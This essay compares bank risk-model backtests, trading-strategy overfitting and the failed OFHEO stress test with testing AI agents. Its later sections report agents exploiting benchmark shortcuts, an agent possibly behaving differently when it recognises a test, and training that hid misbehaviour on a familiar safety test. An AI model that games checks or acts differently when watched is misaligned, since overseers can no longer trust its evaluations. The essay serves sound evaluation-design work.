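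When O'Brien and Szerszen pooled the two periods, the exception rate at every bank but one was statistically compatible with 1%, because years with too few exceptions had offset months with far too many. A longer record can therefore make a bad model look better if validators check only the total. O'Brien and Szerszen also tested whether the exceptions were scattered at random, which revealed the problem at all five banks.

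### Why calm data misled

Most of these banks calculated VaR by historical simulation. In this method, the bank calculates what its current positions would have gained or lost on each day of a past period, ranks the results and takes the loss that marks the worst 1%. The past period at the five US banks ranged from one to five years and averaged about three, and in the summer of 2007 it covered mostly calm markets.

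Such a calculation reacts slowly to new turmoil. UBS used five years of data, or about 1,250 days, so roughly the 13th-worst day set its VaR. If its positions stayed the same, the bank could have had twelve days worse than any in the previous five years without its VaR rising above the worst loss of that calm period. UBS acknowledged in its annual report that a five-year period "may be slow to react to periods of heightened volatility". O'Brien and Szerszen found the same delay in the US data, where VaRs took months to rise while daily profits and losses swung much more widely.

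A shorter memory would have fixed only part of this. The GARCH models that O'Brien and Szerszen tested adjusted faster and their exceptions didn't cluster, but there were still too many exceptions, and the models overreacted to single large losses. UBS also pointed to a breakdown in the usual relationship between its positions and their hedges. If a hedge has offset a position every day for five years, historical simulation will treat the pair as nearly riskless, however fast it updates.

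The rarity of crises makes these problems worse. Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, cite a database in which a typical developed country has a systemic banking crisis in one year out of 43, so a window of three or five years will usually contain none. They also distinguish risk that comes from outside the market, which past prices measure fairly well, from risk that market participants create by reacting to one another. When many banks sell the same securities to save themselves, each sale lowers the price for the rest, and the resulting losses barely show in the data until they happen.

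The Basel Committee had anticipated this in 1996, when it wrote that no VaR model could be immune to shifts in market behaviour because all of them rely on the past. It also foresaw that a single abrupt change could produce ten exceptions, and let supervisors treat such a case more leniently in extraordinary circumstances.

### Stressed VaR and expected shortfall

Regulators' first fix came in 2009, when the Basel Committee told banks to calculate a second figure, stressed VaR. It applies market moves from a twelve-month period of severe losses, such as 2007–08, to a bank's current positions. Banks add it to ordinary VaR when they calculate their capital requirements. The stress period stays in the calculation even after a few quiet years, but it can only include kinds of crisis that have already happened.

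The second fix addressed the size of losses beyond the VaR cut-off. Two trading desks can each have a 99% VaR of $10 million even if one loses $11 million on its bad days and the other loses $100 million. Expected shortfall distinguishes them because it averages the losses beyond the cut-off. The Committee's final standards of January 2016, summarised in Management Solutions' *Minimum capital requirements for market risk* (2016), based capital on expected shortfall over the worst 2.5% of days. For a normal distribution, this is about 2.34 standard deviations, almost the same as a 99% VaR, but it is larger when extreme losses are more common than a normal distribution implies.

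Expected shortfall is harder to estimate than VaR because it depends on the rarest days. O'Brien and Szerszen calculated it for their five banks and found that it understated the average loss beyond VaR during the crisis. They also report that since 2013, banks have had to exclude fees and similar income from the results they use for backtesting.

The Basel Committee now lists the 1996 framework as superseded. The replacement framework still counts exceptions to a 99% VaR over twelve months, because a count is much easier to check than an average of extreme losses, and it keeps the same three zones. Adoption of the new capital rules has been slow, and in 2025 the European Commission postponed the EU's version until January 2027.

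The count is still in everyday use. Deutsche Bank's was four in mid-2025, after US tariff announcements shook markets that April, according to *BNPP, Deutsche among EU banks hit by VAR breaches in April* (2025). One more would have put the bank in the yellow zone.

### The same arithmetic for agents

A tester can treat each run of an agent as a trading day and each harmful run as an exception, but people will accept far fewer harmful runs than one in a hundred. Suppose the retailer's refund agent causes harm in one run out of 1,000. Its chance of completing 250 test runs, the length of Basel's backtest, without a harmful one is 0.999^250, or 78%. At one in 10,000, the chance is about 98%. Nearly every agent that anyone would consider releasing would therefore pass a test of that length.

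Statisticians use a rule of thumb called the "rule of three" for test records with no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The 0.6% limit for 500 letters without a serious error is 3/500.

After 3,000 clean runs, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. If the true rate were any higher, a clean record of that length would occur less than 5% of the time. A 0.1% rate would still mean 1,000 failures in a million tasks, and a large company's agents could complete that many tasks quickly. A tester needs three million clean runs to bring the bound down to one in a million. If one of the 3,000 runs fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/3,000, or 0.16%.

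Basel's graduated penalties might be more useful to agent testers than its specific numbers. The retailer could decide in advance that the agent loses its permission to act without approval after a certain number of harmful actions in a quarter, and that the agent's owner must justify restoring it. Agreeing on the consequences beforehand makes it harder to explain away a bad result. But some harms, such as erasing the whole customer database, should trigger the strongest response the first time.

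### Where the assumptions fail

The rule of three assumes that the runs are independent. Testers often write a few dozen scenarios and run each one many times, and reruns of the same scenario tend to have the same outcome. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. With 30 scenarios, 100 runs of each and a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 runs count as about 59 independent ones. The upper bound on the failure rate is then roughly 5% instead of 0.1%.

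An agent's failures are also likely to cluster after release. If thousands of companies use the same version, a single flaw can affect all of them in the same week. The average failure rate over a year might still look acceptable, as the banks' exception rates did when O'Brien and Szerszen pooled the calm years with the crisis.

A second assumption is that the mix of tasks stays the same. Suppose duplicate accounts appeared in only 30 of the retailer's 3,000 test runs. The upper bound on the failure rate for requests with duplicates is then about 10%, because only 30 runs tested them. If the retailer merges its database with another company's and duplicates turn up in 20% of requests, the bound on the overall failure rate rises to about 2%. That is twenty times the bound in the test report, even though the agent has not changed and the test was honest.

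The agent's success can change the mix of requests it receives. Once customers learn that refunds arrive within minutes, more of them will ask, and some will work out which stories get a refund approved. This is an example of the risk Danielsson and Uthemann describe, in which people's responses to a system make its past record a worse guide.

The last assumption is that somebody observes the harm and scores it. Banks have an advantage because a trading loss appears in the accounts whether or not anyone expected it, although Berkowitz and O'Brien note that trading firms have some discretion over when they report gains and losses, especially on securities that seldom trade. An agent's side effects may not be recorded anywhere. If a grader catches only a fraction d of the harmful runs, the bound becomes 3/(n × d), so a grader that catches a fifth of them raises the bound from 0.1% to 0.5%.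 If the grader never looks for a kind of harm, d is zero and the clean record sets no bound on it.

The count also doesn't measure severity. The Basel Committee advised supervisors to worry more about a loss far above VaR than about one just above it. Testers should likewise record how much damage each failure did. An agent that wrongly deletes one record in each of five runs may be less dangerous than one that deletes every record in a single run.

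### What reruns can fix

Testers can rerun an agent, which is a large advantage over testing against markets. A bank gets one new observation per trading day, and no bank could replay 2007 with half as many subprime securities to see what would have changed. The retailer can restore a copy of its database and run the agent 3,000 times over a weekend. At 50 cents per run, that would cost $1,500. The three million runs needed for a bound of one in a million would cost $1.5 million, which is a lot for a retailer but not for a large AI developer.

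This largely solves the small-sample problem that troubled the Basel Committee, as long as the runs differ enough to count separately. It also helps with changing conditions, because testers can create a rare situation instead of waiting for it to occur. If duplicate accounts appear in all 3,000 runs, the 0.1% bound applies to that situation however common it later becomes. Testers can also borrow from stressed VaR by keeping every past incident in the test set permanently, even when the agent has handled it correctly for years.

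Reruns can't test an agent on a situation nobody has thought of, just as replaying 2002 to 2006 wouldn't have shown a bank the crash. They also don't help if the agent recognises that the imitation shop is a test and behaves differently because of it. And if the developer tries many versions on the same tests and keeps the highest-scoring one, its score will be partly luck.

Checking the results is also much slower than producing them. A person who spends ten minutes comparing the database before and after each run would need 500 hours for 3,000 runs. The tester will probably have to automate the comparison and then measure how much harm the automated check misses, perhaps by planting known damage and counting how much the check finds.

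## What 888 trading strategies showed about overfitting to history

A developer who tests many versions of an agent and keeps the highest scorer has a problem that investors have studied for years. If an investor tests dozens of trading strategies on past prices and keeps the best one, that strategy's record will be partly luck, because some of its rules fit accidents of that period that won't recur. This is overfitting, and it gets worse with every extra strategy the investor tries.

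### How the strategies did after their backtests

Quantopian ran a website where the public could code trading strategies and test them on past prices. *All that Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) compared the backtests of 888 of these strategies with at least six months of later results. Users had finished the strategies before those months began, so they could not have fitted them to the later data.

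The usual score for a strategy is its Sharpe ratio, the average return above that of a safe asset divided by the standard deviation of those excess returns. Multiplying a daily ratio by the square root of the number of trading days in a year, about 252, makes it annual. A strategy that beats the safe asset by 0.05% a day on average, with a standard deviation of 1%, has an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.05 × √252, or about 0.8.

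The backtested Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance. A strategy's volatility, its largest fall from a peak and its use of hedging predicted it better, possibly because users picked strategies for their returns, which would have distorted the other figures less. A machine-learning model that combined many features of the backtests explained 17% of the variation among strategies it had not seen.

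Wiecki and colleagues also found that the more backtests a user had run on a strategy, the further its later results fell short of the backtest. Overfitting would produce this pattern, but it could also arise if users with weak ideas needed more attempts to get a backtest they liked.

The 2.5% figure is weaker evidence of overfitting than it looks, because six months is a short time in which to measure a Sharpe ratio. Suppose nobody had overfitted, the strategies' true Sharpe ratios had a standard deviation of 0.5, and each backtest covered five years. Random error alone would then limit the share of variation explained to about 6%. The later periods also overlapped, so the 888 strategies faced much the same market and were not 888 independent tests.

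Quantopian's users were mostly amateurs, but professionals overfit too. Alpha Architect's *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies* summarises a study of 215 strategies that global investment banks had developed and promoted. The median fall in Sharpe ratio between backtest and live performance was 73%. At that rate, a strategy with a backtested ratio of 1.5 would have delivered about 0.4.

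### The best of many worthless strategies

Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, calculated how good the best backtest should look when none of the strategies has any skill. The true Sharpe ratio of each strategy is zero, but over one year the measured ratio varies around zero roughly as a standard normal variable. The more strategies a researcher tries, the further into the upper tail the best one is likely to fall. For N independent strategies, the expected best ratio is approximately

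(1 − γ) × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(N × e)).

Here Z⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p, γ is the Euler–Mascheroni constant (about 0.577), and e is about 2.718. Luck matters less with more data, so the result is divided by √y for a backtest of y years.

In the main example, a researcher has five years of data and tries 45 strategies. The two Z⁻¹ terms are 2.01 and 2.40, so the formula gives 0.423 × 2.01 + 0.577 × 2.40, or about 2.24. Dividing by √5, which is also about 2.24, gives an expected best Sharpe ratio of 1, which many investors would be glad to have, even though the strategy is worthless.

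| Worthless strategies tried | Expected best Sharpe ratio, one year of data | Expected best, five years | Chance that the best reaches 1, five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 0.70 | 12% |
| 45 | 2.24 | 1.00 | 44% |
| 200 | 2.77 | 1.24 | 92% |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 1.46 | over 99.9% |

The best of 45 strategies tested on five years of data has an expected Sharpe ratio of 1, which means it will reach 1 a little less than half the time. Bailey and colleagues overstated this when they wrote that a researcher who tries more than 45 is "almost guaranteed" to find one that does. Raising the chance to 95% takes about 235 trials, but a computer can run that many backtests very quickly.

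They also searched 8,800 monthly trading rules for the best performer on a made-up price series of 1,000 days, generated at random so that it contained no pattern. The rules differed in the day of entry, the holding period, the point at which to cut losses and whether to bet on a rise or a fall. The best rule had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27. A standard significance test that did not account for the search put the probability that the true ratio was below zero at less than 1%.

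The formula predicts a best ratio of about 1.9 for 8,800 independent rules. The actual best ratio was closer to its prediction for 100, probably because many of the rules were near-copies that bought and sold on almost the same days. Counting every trial can therefore overstate the risk of overfitting, just as counting reruns of one scenario overstates how much testing an agent has had.

### Held-out data, trial records and a higher bar

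The simplest remedy is to choose the strategy on one period and judge it on another. This works only once, because if the researcher dislikes the result and goes back to try another strategy, the held-out period becomes part of the search. Bailey and colleagues add that researchers have often already seen the whole history. They praise two researchers, Leinweber and Sisk, who presented a strategy at a conference and promised to publish its results on the next six months of prices.

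Another remedy is to record every trial. Bailey and colleagues compare hiding failed backtests to an old swindle. A manager emails 10,240 people, telling half that the market will rise and half that it will fall. Each month the manager drops those who received the wrong forecast and repeats the process with the rest. After ten months, ten people have received ten correct forecasts in a row, and they can't tell from their emails that the other 10,230 people received a wrong one.

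A statistician who knows the number of trials can require a higher Sharpe ratio to account for them. The best-known method is the deflated Sharpe ratio, which Bailey and López de Prado proposed in 2014. Its threshold, SR₀, is the expected best ratio from N trials without skill, scaled by how widely the trials' ratios vary. For a strategy with a measured ratio SR over T returns, the deflated ratio is Φ[(SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) / D], where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and D adjusts for lopsidedness and extreme values in the returns. A result above 0.95 counts as significant.

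Gencay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation?*, applied all three remedies to strategies invented by an AI agent. The agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-4.1, proposed 100 strategies for trading large US stocks. It could build them only from an approved list of tools, so the system could log every backtest automatically. On data from 2017 to 2021, the best strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 1.69, compared with 1.15 for holding the stocks. But the log contained 102 trials, which put the threshold at 1.21, and the deflated ratio came to 0.86. On data from 2022 to 2025, which the agent had not seen, the strategy's Sharpe ratio was 0.18. It returned about 5% over those four years, while holding the stocks returned 41%.

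Gencay also included a strategy that cheated by using the next day's return. Its Sharpe ratio was about 35 on the first period and 51.5 on the second, and its deflated ratio was 1.00, the maximum. Correcting for the number of trials can't catch this kind of cheating, because the strategy's success didn't come from luck. Testing on held-out data can't catch it either if the next day's returns leak into that data too. Gencay's system prevented it only by giving the agent no access to the next day's prices.

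A full record can also show that a test was too short to support any conclusion. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026), which compared AI decision models with the market, logged 545 trials, but its test lasted only 139 days. The threshold for one strategy was 0.26 per day, or about 4 annualized, far above anything the strategies achieved.

### Leaked answers and familiar tests

Testing an agent on a benchmark whose answers are in its training data is much like backtesting a trading strategy with access to tomorrow's prices. SWE-bench Verified, for a time the standard test of coding agents, consists of 500 real bugs in open-source software. For each bug, the agent has to write a fix that passes tests it cannot see. The bugs, the original fixes and much of the discussion about them are on the public web, where AI developers collect training data.

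OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a check for leaks in which GPT-5 questioned three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for at least some tasks. Another model, GPT-5.2, had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter with a specific name that the task description never mentioned. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the name and roughly which later release of the software had introduced the parameter.

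Developers can overfit without any leak if they submit many versions and publish the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two unnamed models, and found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a competitor, but the experiment in which they entered two identical copies of a Cohere model is easy to interpret. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them.

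Bailey's formula gives a rough estimate of how much picking the best of 27 versions inflates the score. The 95% margins on those two scores were about 21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11. With that much error, if all 27 versions were equally good, the best score would be about 22 points too high on average. Meta's versions were presumably not equally good, and choosing the best of several real candidates is sensible, but the published score would still include some luck.

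Overfitting to a safety test is more serious than overfitting to Chatbot Arena, where an inflated score may do little harm because the site ranks chatbots by popularity. In May 2026 Anthropic reported that it had trained a model to behave well in ethical dilemmas resembling one of its own tests for harmful behaviour by agents. The model then misbehaved less often on that test, but a separate set of automated audits, which the training had not imitated, showed no reduction in misbehaviour. Anthropic called this kind of training risky because it removes little of the misbehaviour and makes the rest harder to detect.

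The result resembles a good backtest followed by poor live performance, and the held-out audits exposed it. Anthropic also found that other training material, including fictional stories about AIs behaving admirably, did improve behaviour beyond the familiar test. A developer with only the familiar test could not have told which improvements extended beyond it.

### Agent benchmarks with faulty scoring

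Benchmark scores for agents often don't measure what they are supposed to, whereas a Sharpe ratio at least does, since the arithmetic of profit and loss is not in dispute. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) examined ten popular benchmarks. Seven had tasks that an agent could pass without the skill being tested, or could not pass even with it. Seven had scoring that could count a failure as a success or a success as a failure.

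One of the benchmarks tests customer-service agents for an airline. Some customers ask for things the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse. A program that returned nothing passed these tasks because it had not changed the ticket. It scored 38%, more than an agent built on GPT-4o. A test of the retailer's refund agent could have the same flaw, since a program that does nothing will never delete a customer record. Testers should run such a program through their tests before they trust a good score.

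In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used an AI auditor to examine 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It reported major faults in 20.6% of the agent tasks and 42.2% of the safety and alignment tasks, the highest rate of any field. The auditor makes mistakes. On three benchmarks with known faults, only 41% to 58% of its findings closely matched the known ones. Its precision is probably higher than that, because some of its other findings were real faults that people had missed. Even if half its findings on safety and alignment tasks were wrong, about a fifth of those tasks would still be faulty.

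Agents can exploit some of these faults. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) reviewed 2,385 runs on 15 agent benchmarks in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*. Where they could compare scores on the same task with and without an unintended shortcut, the shortcut added between 0.45 and 1.00 to a score with a maximum of 1. Buntz (2026) reported in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* that the team built a program that got full marks on six of eight agent benchmarks without solving a task.

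Faults in a benchmark can also make agents look worse than they are. OpenAI had engineers review 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that one of its models often failed. At least 59.4% had serious flaws, usually tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-Bench Pro. It later withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of the newer benchmark's tasks were broken too.

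By then the best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only 70% of the tasks were sound, a model that passed 80% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those had tests so lax that an incomplete fix could pass. Others required details that the task never gave, so a model could pass only by a lucky guess or because it had seen the answer. Faulty tasks and leaked answers therefore compound each other, and a rising score may partly reflect both.

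### Which remedies transfer

Testing on held-out data is the method that transfers best to AI agents. OpenAI now favours tests that experts write privately, which keeps the answers out of the training data. But a private test becomes less reliable if the developer runs every new version on it and uses the scores to decide what to change. It is safer to follow Leinweber and Sisk by freezing the agent first, then testing it on tasks written after that. The retailer could do this cheaply with next week's refund requests, on a copy of its database.

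Keeping tests private also has a drawback for AI agents that it doesn't have in finance. Outsiders found many of the faults in agent benchmarks because the tasks were public. If a developer keeps its safety tests secret, nobody outside can discover that a program can pass them by doing nothing. An independent reviewer could inspect the tests in confidence, and the developer could publish them after it stops using them.

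Recording trials should be easy, because developers already run their tests by computer. Singh and colleagues want Chatbot Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit each company to a stated number of private versions at a time, such as three. Gencay suggests judging a coding agent on a hidden test set and correcting for the number of fixes it tried against the visible one, but has not tested this approach outside finance.

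Correcting for multiple trials is easy if the number of versions tested is reported accurately. Suppose the retailer writes 20 versions of the refund agent's instructions, each of which causes harm in 1% of runs, and tests each version 300 times. Any given version has only a 5% chance of causing no harm in its 300 runs, but the chance that at least one of the 20 causes none is about 63%. The retailer could pick that version, apply the rule of three and report with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, without mentioning the other 19.

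To correct for having tested 20 versions, the retailer can divide the 5% error rate by 20, which raises the number of clean runs it needs from about 300 to about 600. Or it can run the winning version on 300 new scenarios and apply the rule of three to those runs alone. Either would be a small burden compared with the harm a bad version could do.

Training is harder to correct for than selection. The formula assumes that each trial is a blind draw, but training uses the results of one round to improve the next. A single training run on scenarios that resemble a test can overfit to that test more than hundreds of blind attempts would. The number of training and testing rounds is worth disclosing, but it can't simply be used as N in the formula.

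A developer should also disclose whether its training material resembled the test. Anthropic disclosed that it trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on prompts similar to its test for harmful behaviour by agents, so readers can give less weight to that model's score on the test. Anthropic left such prompts out of the training for Claude Opus 4.5.

Disclosure covers only the overlaps that the developer knows about. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticises Anthropic for letting training affect its models' written reasoning, which Anthropic had meant to leave alone to keep it useful as evidence. Redwood Research warns that developers can make such mistakes in many ways, for example by generating training and test scenarios with the same method. Someone outside the training team could write the final test without using the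 team's scenarios or its methods for generating them.

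## The stress test that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac passed before they failed

A test can miss serious problems even when outsiders write it. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two companies at the centre of US housing finance, passed a government stress test every quarter for six years and then collapsed. They buy mortgages from lenders or guarantee them against default, and in mid-2008 they held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of home loans.

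In 1992 Congress created the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO) to regulate Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and told it to base a capital requirement on a stress test. OFHEO needed almost ten years to finish the test, which took effect in 2002. That year Joseph Stiglitz and two other economists wrote, in a paper published by Fannie Mae, that companies meeting the standard had an "effectively zero" risk of insolvency. Frame, Gerardi and Willen later rebuilt the test to find out why it had missed the danger (*The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, 2015).

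### How the test worked

Every quarter, OFHEO calculated how much capital each company would need to survive ten years of bad conditions, then added 30% for failures of management and operations. Congress had specified two interest rate scenarios. In one, the yield on ten-year government bonds rose by 75%, and in the other it fell by half, with the change generally capped at six percentage points. A yield of 4% would move to 7% or 2% over twelve months and stay there for nine years. Each company had to hold enough capital for whichever scenario was worse for it.

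Congress told OFHEO to find the worst regional experience on record for mortgage losses. OFHEO chose loans from 1983 and 1984 in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Oklahoma. It took its house prices from Texas and three neighbouring states between 1984 and 1993. Those prices rose about 2% over the first ten quarters, then fell 11% from peak to trough.

A statistical model used these conditions to estimate the chance that a borrower would default or repay early in a given quarter. It also used facts such as the loan's age, its size relative to the home's value, and the probability that the borrower now owed more than the home was worth. OFHEO set the model's parameters from a 10% sample of the companies' mortgages, which lenders had made between 1979 and 1997. It then ran each company's current loans through the model and added up ten years of fees and losses, assuming the company would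 take on no new loans.

### Good ratings until the last fortnight

On 9 June 2008 OFHEO (2008) rated both companies "adequately capitalized" as of the end of March. Its director repeated the phrase on 10 July in *Statement of OFHEO Director James B. Lockhart* (Lockhart, 2008). On 22 August OFHEO's successor, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), proposed the same rating for Freddie Mac in a letter to its chief executive, *Notice of Proposed Capital Classification at June 30, 2008* (Dickerson, 2008). Fifteen days later, FHFA's memo *Proposed Appointment of the Federal Housing Finance Agency as Conservator* (2008) recommended putting Freddie Mac under government control. The government took over both companies that weekend, and the Treasury eventually gave them $187.5 billion.

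Both companies held far more capital than the stress test required. FHFA figures show that at the end of June, Fannie Mae needed $36.3 billion under the test and had $55.6 billion, while Freddie Mac needed $20.1 billion and had $42.9 billion. Freddie Mac's requirement had fallen by nearly a quarter since March, during a housing crash.

After the takeover, the agency's director used his discretion to change both June ratings to "undercapitalized", partly because the companies could no longer raise capital or borrow on normal terms and their credit losses were getting worse. He was free to look beyond the formula and reached the right answer, but too late for it to matter.

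### The test rerun with later data

Frame and colleagues concentrated on thirty-year fixed-rate mortgages, which made up about 75% of the companies' business. They lacked the companies' own records, so they used a commercial data set that identified which loans the companies had acquired.

OFHEO's model was first tested with the house prices and interest rates that actually occurred, so that a mild scenario could not explain any errors. At the end of 2007, the model still predicted that only about 0.5% of loans would default within two years. The actual figure was about 2%, and it rose to 2.5% in 2008.

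Next they re-estimated the model every quarter from the most recent seven years of data, which OFHEO could have done at the time. This cut the errors after 2006 by about half. In data from before 2000, a loan for more than 90% of a home's value was about four times as likely to default as one for less than 60%, but by the end of 2008 it was 16 times as likely.

The final version added credit scores, loan documentation, and county-level unemployment and house prices. It predicted the surge in defaults, then overestimated them from 2008 to 2010. Most of the improvement came from the county data. Credit scores and documentation made little difference, which is surprising because people often blame careless lending for the crash.

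Frame and colleagues then ran each version through the ten-year stress test, once with OFHEO's house prices and once with the actual path of prices after 2006. They recorded when estimated losses exceeded 0.45% of the loans, the minimum capital the law required for guarantees.

| Version of the model | Losses pass 0.45%, OFHEO's house prices | Losses pass 0.45%, actual house prices | Estimated loss in Q3 2008, OFHEO's house prices |
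|---|---|---|---|
| OFHEO's original | Q3 2008 | Q4 2007 | 0.51% |
| Re-estimated every quarter | Q4 2007 | Almost a year earlier | 1.7% |
| Re-estimated, with added variables | Q2 2007 | By Q3 2006 | 3.7% |

Three-quarters of $5.2 trillion is $3.9 trillion, so the original model's estimate comes to about $20 billion. The fullest version's estimate comes to about $144 billion, which is much closer to what the rescue cost.

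The fullest version benefits from hindsight, because the variables worth trying were well known by 2015. The version that only updates the parameters better reflects what OFHEO could have known, and it gave about nine months' more warning than the original.

### A mild scenario, stale parameters and a fixed rule

The rerun shows the separate effects of two of the test's faults. The warning would have come in the fourth quarter of 2007 if OFHEO had kept its old parameters but used the real house prices, or if it had kept its mild scenario but updated the parameters. Correcting either fault alone would have given about nine months' warning, while correcting both and adding the extra variables would have given two years.

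The mild scenario is the easier of the two to excuse. House prices fell by almost 18% nationally, which had never happened in the period the index covered. Frame and colleagues also point out that a scenario severe enough to prevent every failure might cost more than the failures, since companies that must hold more capital charge more for their guarantees. However, they criticise the ten quarters of rising prices at the start. Mortgages are most likely to default in their first few years, so OFHEO's scenario did not expose new loans to falling prices when they were most vulnerable.

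OFHEO had less excuse for leaving the parameters alone, because new loan data arrived constantly. It did so because the test was fixed by rule, which was the third fault. Congress had required OFHEO to publish the test, take public comments on it and make it specific enough for anyone with the data to reproduce. "The model can't be a black box," OFHEO's acting director told Congress in 1999. OFHEO published every equation and parameter, and any material change to one would have required public notice, comments, clearance by other agencies and republication.

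OFHEO would also have had to confront Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which spent $172.4 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007. Congress set OFHEO's budget every year. While OFHEO was investigating Fannie Mae's accounts, its initial budget for 2005 barred it from spending the money until its director was replaced. In the terms of bank guidance, OFHEO had expertise and formal independence but lacked the standing to get anything changed.

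The test assumed no new loans, which caused a problem that better data could not fix. More than half of the companies' mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007, so no test in 2005 could have included them. Even the most complete rerun of the test found both companies safe in 2005. Congress's auditors had advised OFHEO in 2002 to leave out new business because any forecast of it would be speculative.

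Agents have the same problem when an owner extends their permissions after a test. The retailer might test its refund agent with access to payments only, then add the customer database a month later because the agent had done well. The retailer would be guessing at which tools the agent will have next year, but it could test the agent now with the two or three that staff are already asking for.

### What the Federal Reserve changed

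In February 2009 US authorities ran a stress test on the 19 largest banks, each with more than $100 billion in assets. Investors believed the results, partly because the Treasury had promised capital to any bank that was found to need more and could not raise it itself. The Federal Reserve then made the test annual and tied it to capital requirements.

The design of the Fed's stress test avoided OFHEO's worst mistakes. The Fed writes new scenarios each year and estimates losses with its own models, using data that the banks supply. Until recently, it published only an outline of those models, so it could replace an outdated parameter without first seeking public comment, and a bank could not easily calculate its result in advance.

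The scenarios also became harsher. In the 2026 version, house prices fall about 30%, nearly three times the drop OFHEO assumed, and commercial property prices fall 39%, according to RegReport's *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests* (2026). Unemployment peaks at 10%.

### Silicon Valley Bank and the missing scenario

Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023 after customers withdrew $42 billion in a day. The bank had put their deposits into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. The Fed published a review of its own supervision that April. Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, led the review.

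The bank never took the Fed's stress test. It had grown past the $100 billion threshold in 2021, but under the rules for newly large banks, its first test wasn't due until 2024. The test might not have helped, because the Fed's main scenarios for 2022 and 2023 combined a deep recession with low or falling interest rates, which would have raised the value of the bank's bonds.

According to the review, the bank's own models had shown it exceeding its internal limits on long-term interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022 the bank changed a model assumption so that deposits appeared to stay longer. The change, which the review called poorly supported, lowered the modeled risk without reducing the actual risk on the balance sheet.

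A made-up example shows how much this assumption matters. A bank with $10 billion of capital holds $100 billion of bonds that lose 6% of their value for each percentage point that rates rise, so a two-point rise costs it $12 billion. It also has $90 billion of low-interest deposits, which become more valuable to the bank as rates rise, provided that they stay. If the model assumes they stay for two years on average, the gain is about $3.6 billion, and the bank looks nearly insolvent after a net loss of $8.4 billion. If the model assumes five years, the net loss is only $3 billion and the bank looks fairly healthy.

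A validator with real authority would have asked for evidence before accepting the new assumption. The Fed's examiners did not formally criticise the bank's interest-rate modelling until November 2022, four months before the bank failed.

Writing new scenarios each year therefore protects less than it seems to if they are all versions of the same recession. OFHEO's rigid test did better in this one respect, because Congress had required each quarterly test to include a steep rise in interest rates. In 2024 the Fed added exploratory scenarios with rising rates and stress on deposits, but the results did not affect any bank's capital requirement.

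### Should banks see the test in advance?

In December 2024, groups representing the large banks sued the Fed for more openness. In October 2025, the Fed proposed to publish its models in full and take public comments every year on its scenarios and on important changes to the models.

Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision since 2025, argued that the Fed's stress-test programme had suffered from limited transparency, unreasonable swings from year to year and the lack of a meaningful appeals process, ABA Banking Journal (2025) reported. She also argued that fairness requires clear and transparent rules for regulated firms, as quoted in RegReport's *Fed opens stress tests to public comment, citing need for transparency* (2025). A capital requirement can cost a bank billions of dollars, and one set by a secret model is hard to contest. Outsiders can also find errors in a published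 model.

Barr (2025) was the only governor to vote against the proposal. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, he said he expected banks to buy more of the assets whose risks the models underestimated. They could also use hedges that reduce losses in the test but would be unrealistic to maintain in a crisis. If every large bank did this, they would all hold the same assets with underestimated risks, and banks might stop developing their own risk models, a danger he called a "model monoculture".

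Barr's other main objection was that the models would ossify, as OFHEO's had, because each change would need a lengthy public review. He expected the comments to push requirements down, since banks would complain about whatever raised them and ignore whatever lowered them. Three of the revised models already projected capital ratios about one percentage point higher than before, a difference he put at roughly $115 billion. The Fed expected a revised revenue model to offset most of that, but Barr doubted the offset would last. He also objected that the mortgage model ignored regional differences in losses, which seems a serious weakness given how much county data improved the OFHEO rerun.

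The history of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac supports the ossification argument better than the gaming one, because the test's frozen parameters did measurable damage. Frame and colleagues say that a fully published test would have let the companies take risks that the model missed, but the loan data contain only modest signs of this. Credit scores on new loans fell slightly, and loans with reduced documentation made up about a tenth of the companies' mortgages in early 2005 and grew modestly after that.

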